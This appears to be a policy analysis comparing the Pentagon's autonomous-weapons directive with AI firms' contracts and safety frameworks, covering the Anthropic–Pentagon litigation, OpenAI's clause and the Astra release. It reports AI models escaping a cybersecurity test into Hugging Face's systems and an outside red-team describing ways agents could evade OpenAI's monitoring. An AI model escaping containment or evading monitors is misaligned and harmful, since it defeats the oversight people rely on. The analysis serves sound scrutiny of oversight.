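A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for the command's creation. Its chief executive is Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. His deputy, Max Strasiser, is a Navy SEAL who has led the development of uncrewed systems. Both report directly to Hegseth. Vincent reports that they plan to consult Congress on the command's powers by December 31, 2026, and to send the president a candidate for commander by January 7, 2027.

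The plan has clear military advantages, and it would change how the directive works in practice. At present a service buys a weapon and a combatant command uses it, so at least two organizations could notice that a supposedly semi-autonomous drone can choose its own targets. If one command both bought and used the drone, and had orders to move fast, it could classify the drone, train the operators, set the rules for its use and judge whether the operators were following them. Software that changes every few weeks would routinely raise the question of whether an update "substantially differs," and the same people would usually answer it.

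The Senate Armed Services Committee favors creating a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command, and its summary of the defense bill lists permission to establish one among its Pentagon reforms. Such a command could strengthen the human-judgment standard, since it would train specialists who know what their machines can and cannot do, and poor training was a large part of what went wrong with Patriot. The announcement and the published parts of the plan are about speed, cost and scale, and leave open whether the commander will also be responsible for deciding how much human judgment is appropriate.

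### Which restraints depend on the wording

Hegseth and his officials could already field autonomous weapons faster without editing the directive. Because it sets no minimum time for a review, they could approve an offensive tank-hunting drone on the day a service submitted it. The Deputy Secretary could waive both reviews after deciding the military need was urgent. A program office could treat a swarm as semi-autonomous by interpreting "specific target group" broadly. The department could also keep the requirement for realistic tests while paying few people to check them. In all these cases, officials could maintain that the weapon allowed an appropriate level of human judgment, and no outsider could prove them wrong from the directive's text.

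Other steps would need new wording or a waiver. A service would need senior approval to field a weapon that selects people as targets, even to defend a base. Adding a stop button to an attack drone would not qualify it for the defensive exemptions. Building a drone that kept searching beyond the time and area its commander intended would also require new wording. These restraints are in the directive's more exact provisions, on exemptions and on the limits of an engagement. Anyone who wanted to loosen them would have to change the text openly, and Human Rights Watch and others would compare the versions line by line, as they did in 2023.

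The policy requires three senior officials to sign, but it cannot ensure that any of them is willing to refuse. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, is one of the reviewers before formal development begins. He also leads Project Meridian, which Hegseth announced alongside the new command to identify the technologies the military must master. Its co-directors include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of Anduril, which makes the Altius drones. Meridian does not approve weapons, and nothing suggests that Michael has treated a review lightly. But he is responsible for both promoting new technology and stopping it when necessary, and there is no public case of any reviewer refusing approval.

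If Congress passes the Senate's provisions, a secretary will no longer be able to abolish the review by reissuing a directive, and the testing office will be legally required to examine autonomous weapons, though it may not have the staff to do so. The records of target selection and the database of near misses may matter more than the wording of the human-judgment standard, because they would let someone outside a program compare what officials approved with what the weapon did.

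## What happened when AI companies' contracts used the same wording

While Congress debated limits on autonomous weapons, two of the Pentagon's AI suppliers were negotiating limits in their contracts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its ban on two uses and lost its military business. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, signed a contract that refers to Directive 3000.09.

### How the dispute unfolded

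US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and couldn't see how the military used the model. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won contracts of the same size, according to the Congressional Research Service.

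In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept exchanging draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary who is also one of the reviewers of autonomous weapons.

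Press reports said that American forces had used Claude in the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a military software contractor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about a sensitive operation "raised material doubts" about whether the company might disable its software. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the district court's order, noted that Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it.

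On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential rather than ban it as a danger, and use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide it without restrictions.

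Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on March 3, and the next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

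### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two procurement statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9. In San Francisco, Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the government on March 26. On April 8, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Without deciding who was right, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts.

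The Congressional Research Service described the April order as undoing Lin's injunction, but the two orders concerned separate designations. Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Lin's order still blocked the government in the California case and that the administration was appealing it.

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The statute in her case covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system. The government had backed away from its argument that Anthropic had secret access to Claude after the military installed it, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, largely because of the company's public criticism. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it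 a fair hearing. She also accepted that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from another company.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on September 25, by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that no hostile motive is necessary, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic had no remote off switch, but this did not reassure the majority, because the company shapes each new version of Claude through training and the military cannot keep using old versions forever.

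The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). One such case in Lin's order involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The episode shows that a model's training can interfere with a customer's work, but it is poor evidence that a company would deliberately cripple a military operation.

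Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring subversive and deceptive acts, not open enforcement of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that the next supplier would have to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

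On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not publicly answered by the start of December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it will probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law stands and keeps Claude out of the department's information systems, including those its contractors work on. Lin's ruling set aside only the other designation and the wider ban.

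### Reliability and the chain of command

Anthropic argued that the most advanced AI systems, including its own, were still too unreliable to power autonomous weapons, though Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense." In a January email to Michael, he said that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, not from second-guessing how the department ran its operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On surveillance, he worried that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. If so, a use could be lawful and still do serious harm.

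The argument from reliability could stop applying as models improve. It also overlaps with the directive, which already requires realistic tests that a model confusing tanks with tractors ought to fail. Anthropic's limit would therefore matter mainly if the Pentagon tested badly or rushed. That is a reasonable concern because the administration has proposed cutting the independent testing office's budget by two-thirds.

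The department answered that, within the law, the chain of command decides how to use its tools. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Michael claimed that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions, and later said its leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If they did say that, his alarm is understandable, because a commander would not want to have to call a supplier during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond the usage limits.

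Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the department's case more calmly than Hegseth did. He argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a military that depends on an AI supplier faces operational uncertainty if the supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That is a good reason not to sign a contract with such a supplier, but a much weaker reason to label it a threat, since Hegseth said he had many other vendors to choose from.

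The Pentagon and Anthropic sometimes sounded as if they agreed about weapons. In February the Pentagon's spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. But under Directive 3000.09, a commander who assesses an area and decides to launch a weapon has exercised human judgment. A drone that then found its own targets could satisfy Parnell's statement and still break Anthropic's terms.

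The word "lawful" also sets few limits on weapons. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or their reliability. The law of war still applies, but the directive is department policy, not a statute. A supplier that had agreed to "any lawful use" without further conditions might have no grounds to object if officials skipped the directive's senior review.

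### OpenAI's clause, phrase by phrase

OpenAI got more than that because its contract mentions department policy. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for the Pentagon, includes the passage on weapons. The passage first allows use "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law, operational requirements" and well-established safety protocols. This is essentially the permission Anthropic refused to give. The department decides what its operations require and can write most of its own protocols, so these conditions do little to limit the permission.

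The clause then bars the department from using the system "to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires human *judgment*, which American diplomats deliberately distinguished from control. The directive mentions control over the choice of targets only when defining semi-autonomous weapons, and it allows autonomous weapons that pass the senior review or receive a waiver. Read literally, the clause would therefore allow OpenAI's model to direct an autonomous weapon that had passed the review.

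OpenAI could reply that "human control" is shorthand for whatever the directive requires. A court might accept that reading, but the company would gain little, because the contract would then forbid uses without an appropriate level of human judgment, and the department decides what level is appropriate.

The word "independently" narrows the limit further. A program that proposes targets to an officer doesn't direct weapons independently, even if the officer approves them hastily. The clause also bars the system from taking over other high-stakes decisions, but only where "the same authorities" require human approval, so it again depends partly on the department's own policy.

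The passage ends by citing the January 25, 2023 version of the directive and requiring rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. OpenAI maintains that the contract holds the department to the laws and policies "as they exist today", even if they later change. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

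Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that the published words do not freeze the law. In their view, the sentence about testing describes the directive but does not make following it a duty under the contract, and "lawful" means lawful when the department uses the system. They rely partly on *United States v. Winstar* (1996), a Supreme Court case about savings banks that regulators had promised favorable accounting rules, which Congress later abolished. The banks' agreements required them to follow applicable law, but that requirement did not preserve the old rules, though the government could still owe damages for breaking its promise. A contract can try to freeze the law with an express clause, but OpenAI has not published one, and Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a court would enforce such a clause against the government.

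Their argument works better for statutes than for the directive. A Pentagon contract cannot limit Congress's power to legislate, but the Pentagon could presumably promise a supplier to keep following a particular version of its own policy, much as a buyer can order parts made to a dated specification. The date in OpenAI's contract would help establish such a promise, but the sentence containing it covers only testing and omits both the senior review and the human-judgment requirement. It does require testing to "ensure" that systems perform as intended, a requirement that the 2023 directive had softened.

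Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Howard and Versweyveld quote, points out that the department can change its policies "whenever it wants". Its promise to follow them therefore commits it to little more than obeying whatever rules it has at the time. The promise still has some value, because OpenAI may end the contract if the department violates it. But the company would first have to show that officials had broken a policy that they interpret themselves.

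On March 2 OpenAI published firmer language on surveillance that it had agreed on with the department. The text prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals", including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. It still has gaps, since it covers only intentional surveillance and refers to applicable laws, but readers can tell roughly what it forbids. The update added no language on weapons.

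The way OpenAI supplies its model protects better against misuse in weapons than its contract's wording does. It provides the model only through the cloud, runs its own safety software, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the government. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. That argument is sound for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in a data center could still choose targets and send orders to weapons that remain in contact. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS expect lethal decisions to move into software of that kind. OpenAI's filters and staff would have to catch such a use, and they at least give the company a way to detect and block it without first winning an argument over what "human control" means.

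### What the June memorandum does to these limits

The White House memorandum that ordered a new version of the directive also bars suppliers from being able to disable the AI systems they provide. It orders agencies to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy. General procurement policy thus came to address Michael's fear that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation.

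Lin found that once the military had installed a version of Claude, Anthropic could not access, alter or shut it down. Changing the model meant training a new one, which the department would test before using. Military users have good reason to reject software that a supplier can switch off remotely, but on these findings Claude was not such software. Anthropic's limits on use were promises in a contract, and breaking them would not disable the model.

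OpenAI's arrangement is harder to reconcile with the ban. The company says it has "full discretion" over its safety software, and it can update the filters that check for forbidden uses. If officials decided that blocking a request counts as disabling the system, they would be objecting to OpenAI's strongest protection. They could instead apply the ban only to shutting down the whole service. The stricter reading would cause more trouble for OpenAI, which accepted the Pentagon's terms, than for the company that refused them.

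Because of the order to end contracts, a company that insists on its own limits must consider whether officials will see each refusal as acting against the policy, and how many refusals they will tolerate. While the September ruling stands, the company must also consider the 2018 law, which can shut it out of other contractors' military work. To impose either penalty, the department does not have to show that the company's limit was unreasonable.

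### Who can change a limit and who can check it

| Source of the limit | Example | Who can change it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller's own terms | Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic, though the Pentagon can buy elsewhere | Mostly the Pentagon, since Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude |
| The buyer's policy | OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons | The Pentagon, which must notify Congress of changes to Directive 3000.09 | OpenAI can monitor use, but the Pentagon interprets the policy |
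| A statute | The Senate's draft rules for autonomous weapons | Congress, normally with the president's agreement | Congressional committees, and courts if someone can bring a case |

A seller's limit, however clear, applies only to that seller's product. The Pentagon had an agreement with OpenAI on the day it broke with Anthropic, so Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of autonomous weapons but did not prevent the department from building them with another model. A seller can also weaken its limits to win a contract, as Anthropic did with most of its restrictions before holding firm on two.

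A statute would bind the department whichever company it bought from, and a new secretary could not repeal it. But the Senate draft is also vague, because it leaves "appropriate" undefined. The draft's requirement to record how a system selected each target would help more, because committees and investigators could check the records.

OpenAI could have used a clearer part of the directive, the glossary's definition of an autonomous weapon. A contract could copy that definition and forbid the department to use the model to choose targets in such a weapon. The limit would then stay the same if the Pentagon rewrote its policy, and nobody would need to agree on what "appropriate" means. The department might well have refused. It accepted specific language on surveillance, but OpenAI says the department already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal. The department considers autonomous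 weapons legal and has a procedure for approving them, so a specific ban would have removed an option it wanted to keep.

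## Whether AI companies' safety frameworks work the same way

The companies that sell AI to the Pentagon also publish their own policies, called frontier safety frameworks, on which dangerous abilities in their most capable models should trigger which safeguards. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. The Anthropic and OpenAI documents are structured much like Directive 3000.09. They define categories of danger fairly precisely but use undefined terms for how much protection is enough.

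### "Sufficiently minimize" and "a strong argument"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has a High threshold and a Critical one. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model that reaches Critical must also meet this test during development. In an appendix, OpenAI gives examples of safeguards and cautions that they are not a definitive checklist.

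The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8, 2026, has similar thresholds and describes what any leading developer should show at each one. If a model could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't define a strong argument. It presents these standards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot promise to follow alone. It makes a firmer promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, decide whether the assessment behind each report is adequate.

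OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, like the Pentagon's directive on weapons, are clearer about which systems need scrutiny than about what a system must do to pass. OpenAI would rate a model Critical for self-improvement if, for several months, it made generational advances possible in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. Anthropic's equivalent threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has doubled the pace of progress.

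Even the thresholds require a good deal of judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating research, but acknowledged in its log of policy changes that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

### Who decides and who finds out

| Question | Directive 3000.09 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
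|---|---|---|---|
| What is the open term? | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | "A strong argument" that risk is contained | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk |
| Who judges? | Three senior officials, or the military service if the weapon is exempt | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and a trust in some cases | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
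| Are the judges separate from the builders? | Partly, since they sit outside the program office but in the same department | Only the trust is | No, though a board committee oversees them |
| What escapes the main review? | Semi-autonomous weapons, most supervised defenses, and non-lethal weapons used against equipment | Internal models that Anthropic does not consider significantly riskier than those it has already reported on | Models with no plausible chance of crossing a new threshold |
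| Who can waive it? | The Deputy Secretary, for urgent military need | Nobody, but the board can change the policy | Leaders can reject the group's advice, and can adjust safeguards after a rival's risky release |
| Who outside is told? | Congressional committees | The public, in redacted reports, and sometimes outside reviewers | The public, in summaries for major releases |
| When must the text be reviewed? | Yearly, under the June 2026 memorandum | No fixed date | No fixed date |

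Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to hold the company to its public mission. The trust and the board must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. Otherwise they learn of the decision afterwards.

Military services decide whether a weapon is exempt from the senior review, and Anthropic has similar power over its own outside review. That review is required only when a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the public report omits too much for a reader to meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. In July 2026 it clarified that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady, even if AI has made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic reasoned that a steady trend gives no strong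 reason to expect runaway progress. Even so, under this rule AI could plausibly do much of the company's research without any outsider having to review the report.

The trust can ask for an outside review at any time and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers receive the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, and have 30 days to comment. At the Pentagon, by contrast, senior officials have to sign before a weapon goes ahead.

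The companies disclose much more than the Pentagon does, so their critics have more information to work with than critics of the directive. The Pentagon will not say how many weapons have passed its senior review. Anthropic publishes its reasoning and shows the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Its staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside firm checks whether the company followed its own procedures, though not whether its decisions were sound. OpenAI publishes test results and its reasons for major releases.

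It is harder to tell how independent the judges are inside OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The framework lets company leaders decide, so even an intact team could only advise.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, included a promise to stop, which the directive never had. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the policy defined levels of ability and the protections each required, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Even then, "adequate" was open to interpretation, but the consequence of falling short was clear.

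The rewrite of February 24, 2026 removed that commitment. Anthropic argued that one company cannot control the total risk. If it paused while less careful rivals carried on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

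Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. The first applies when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and it has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, and it must then at least match them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

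A clear lead looks rare, since Dario Amodei says American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". Proof that every rival is careful would be rarer still. The policy requires no delay when several companies are close together and some are careless, which is also when a pause would set Anthropic back most.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself to the policy whatever happened. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that the old policy had clearly been presented as unconditional, and that making it conditional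 was a "massive" change.

Karnofsky is right about what Anthropic was allowed to do, but the commenter has the better argument about the promise's purpose. Outsiders could rely on the promise only if it held when rivals were moving fast, and Anthropic cited that condition when it dropped the promise. In November 2026, the signers of a public statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organizers cited the dropped commitment, and the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

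#### A delay that no policy required

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company acted as a precaution and not in response to an incident. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

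Anthropic's delay is good evidence for Karnofsky's side, because no rule forced it and six weeks is a long time in this race. Since April the policy has explicitly stated that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. But Anthropic chose when to start the delay and will choose when to end it, and nobody outside could have demanded it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interest and sometimes does not. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the standard Anthropic holds up for others to copy "woefully inadequate".

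The Pentagon never had to make a change this visible. Officials could speed up weapons programs and keep the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" because hardly anything they did would plainly contradict it. Anthropic's promise was specific enough to break, so when the company no longer wanted to be bound by it, it had to rewrite the policy publicly and explain why.

### OpenAI's release of a model it rated Critical

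OpenAI's framework was firmest about Critical models. It required OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had no such model in April 2025 and expected to update the framework again before it had one.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without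 a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it on September 3.

#### What OpenAI did in between

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models intended for release. At publication, the largest planned run was still on hold, and much of the work on Astra had stopped until engineers could move it to more secure systems. OpenAI had also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

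OpenAI did not stop all development, since it continued smaller training runs. It could argue that the instruction to halt applied only from the formal rating on September 1, and that it had specified the necessary safeguards by then. The framework allows that reading. But OpenAI set out those safeguards in blog posts, and it had not yet published the revised framework it had expected to publish first. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that a rewrite was under way. In November, OpenAI outlined its safeguards from training to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but it does not seem to have issued a new version of the framework by early December.

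The company therefore wrote the Critical standard in the same weeks it decided that Astra met it. That is a weaker check than the Pentagon's senior review, in which officials apply criteria the department published years earlier. "Appropriate" is as vague as "sufficiently", but the officials did not write the other criteria while a particular weapon was awaiting review.

#### Whether the safeguards were enough

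OpenAI said it was confident because it had trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop unauthorized activity. It also kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers, though it admitted this would block some legitimate defensive work. Its retrospective tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Selected organizations got the model first, and paying customers were to follow within days.

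The retrospective test is less reassuring than it sounds because OpenAI already knew the details of the attack. The directive requires the military to test weapons against adversaries who adapt, and safeguards against hackers need the same kind of testing. Limiting the strongest tools to trusted testers is more reassuring, since it reduces the harm even if some of the other protections fail.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the July attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026) reports. The suit does not concern the later decision to release Astra. It could lead a court to say what adequate safeguards would have been, but no court has said what the Pentagon's human-judgment standard requires.

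Astra also gives little reason to expect firmer wording to help. "Halt further development" is about as plain as such an instruction can be, but OpenAI got past it in less than four weeks by supplying the missing standard itself. Anthropic removed its strict provision, while OpenAI kept its own and found a way to satisfy it. Both companies were free to complete or change the rules they had to follow.

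### Edelman's research on employment law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied a similar problem in employment discrimination law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade employers to discriminate but left much unclear about how they should show that they complied. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she argued that employers filled the gap by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. These signaled that an employer took the law seriously, but an employer could have all of them and change little about whom it hired and promoted. In later work, Edelman argued that judges had come to accept such structures as evidence of compliance, so employers had in effect helped to write the law that bound them.

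OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer work somewhat like compliance offices, and they decide in practice what "sufficient" and "strong" mean. Edelman's argument implies that the existence of an office, a report or a procedure is weak evidence that it affects what a company does. It doesn't show that they have no effect. An equal-opportunity office can change how a company hires, and the delays at both AI companies suggest that somebody inside had influence. Better evidence would be how often the group or the officer opposed a release, and what happened next.

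John Hawley saw Army officials claim "positive human control" on similarly weak evidence. The directive requires the services to certify that operators can exercise appropriate judgment, which makes it easy for them to do the same.

According to GovAI, frontier safety frameworks have already served as a foundation for California's and New York's AI laws and for the European Union's AI Act. In employment, the law came first and companies worked out the details in practice. AI companies wrote their policies before there was much law on the subject, so their terms were in use first. Borrowing from the frameworks may give lawmakers a workable system quickly, but they risk adopting a test that the companies already pass.

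### Evaluators inside the companies

Since the autumn of 2026 both companies have let outside evaluators work within them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

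People with inside access can find things that a company's public reports miss or soften. In an earlier three-week exercise, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes several ways an agent could avoid monitoring and reports that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored when the testing began. OpenAI's August post had described its monitoring as especially focused on the most advanced of those runs, though it acknowledged gaps. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and without the outside test the public would have had only OpenAI's. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning runs that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model.

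Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Bank examiners have stronger backing, because they work for an agency that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR's main power is to publish. The terms the companies have announced cover access and reporting, and do not seem to give evaluators any say over whether a model is released. If an evaluator says publicly that the safeguards are insufficient, the company can still release the model.

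Publishing a critical report can put real pressure on a company, especially one that competes for staff and customers partly on its reputation for safety. That pressure would be weaker if a delay requested by OpenAI pushed the report past a release date, or if a redaction removed the detail that made the criticism persuasive.

The Pentagon's closest equivalent to embedded evaluators is its independent testing office, which is part of the department it checks but, unlike the evaluators, reports to Congress. METR's access depends on an agreement with the company, so Amodei is probably right to want a law behind it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators, risk assessments and audits.

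### Where the comparison with the Pentagon fails

The Pentagon is mainly a buyer. Officials who reject a contractor's unsafe drone lose no income and can order another. An AI company that refuses to release its own model loses sales, and its shareholders notice. Amodei announced the six-week delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. The officials who approve weapons also answer to a civilian secretary and, through him, to an elected president, while OpenAI's leaders answer to a board.

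The law of war applies to American weapons whatever the directive says, and every weapon has to pass a legal review. Much less law backs an AI company's framework, so if "sufficiently minimize" means very little, the model may not have to pass any other test before release.

The companies' policies also take competitors' behavior into account, unlike the Pentagon's directive. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, find that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic's commitments to delay depend on what its competitors are doing. No provision in the directive lets a commander accept less human judgment because Russia has. The White House's complaint in June that rivals care little about human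 oversight adds pressure to allow this, but so far it has not changed the directive's public text.

Once a weapon is fielded, a commander can also still decide where it goes, who operates it and when to switch it off, so some of the judgment that the directive requires takes place in the field. An AI company has no chain of command over its many customers. After release it can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it has to make most of its judgments beforehand. The word "sufficient" therefore matters more in a safety framework than "appropriate" does in a weapons program.

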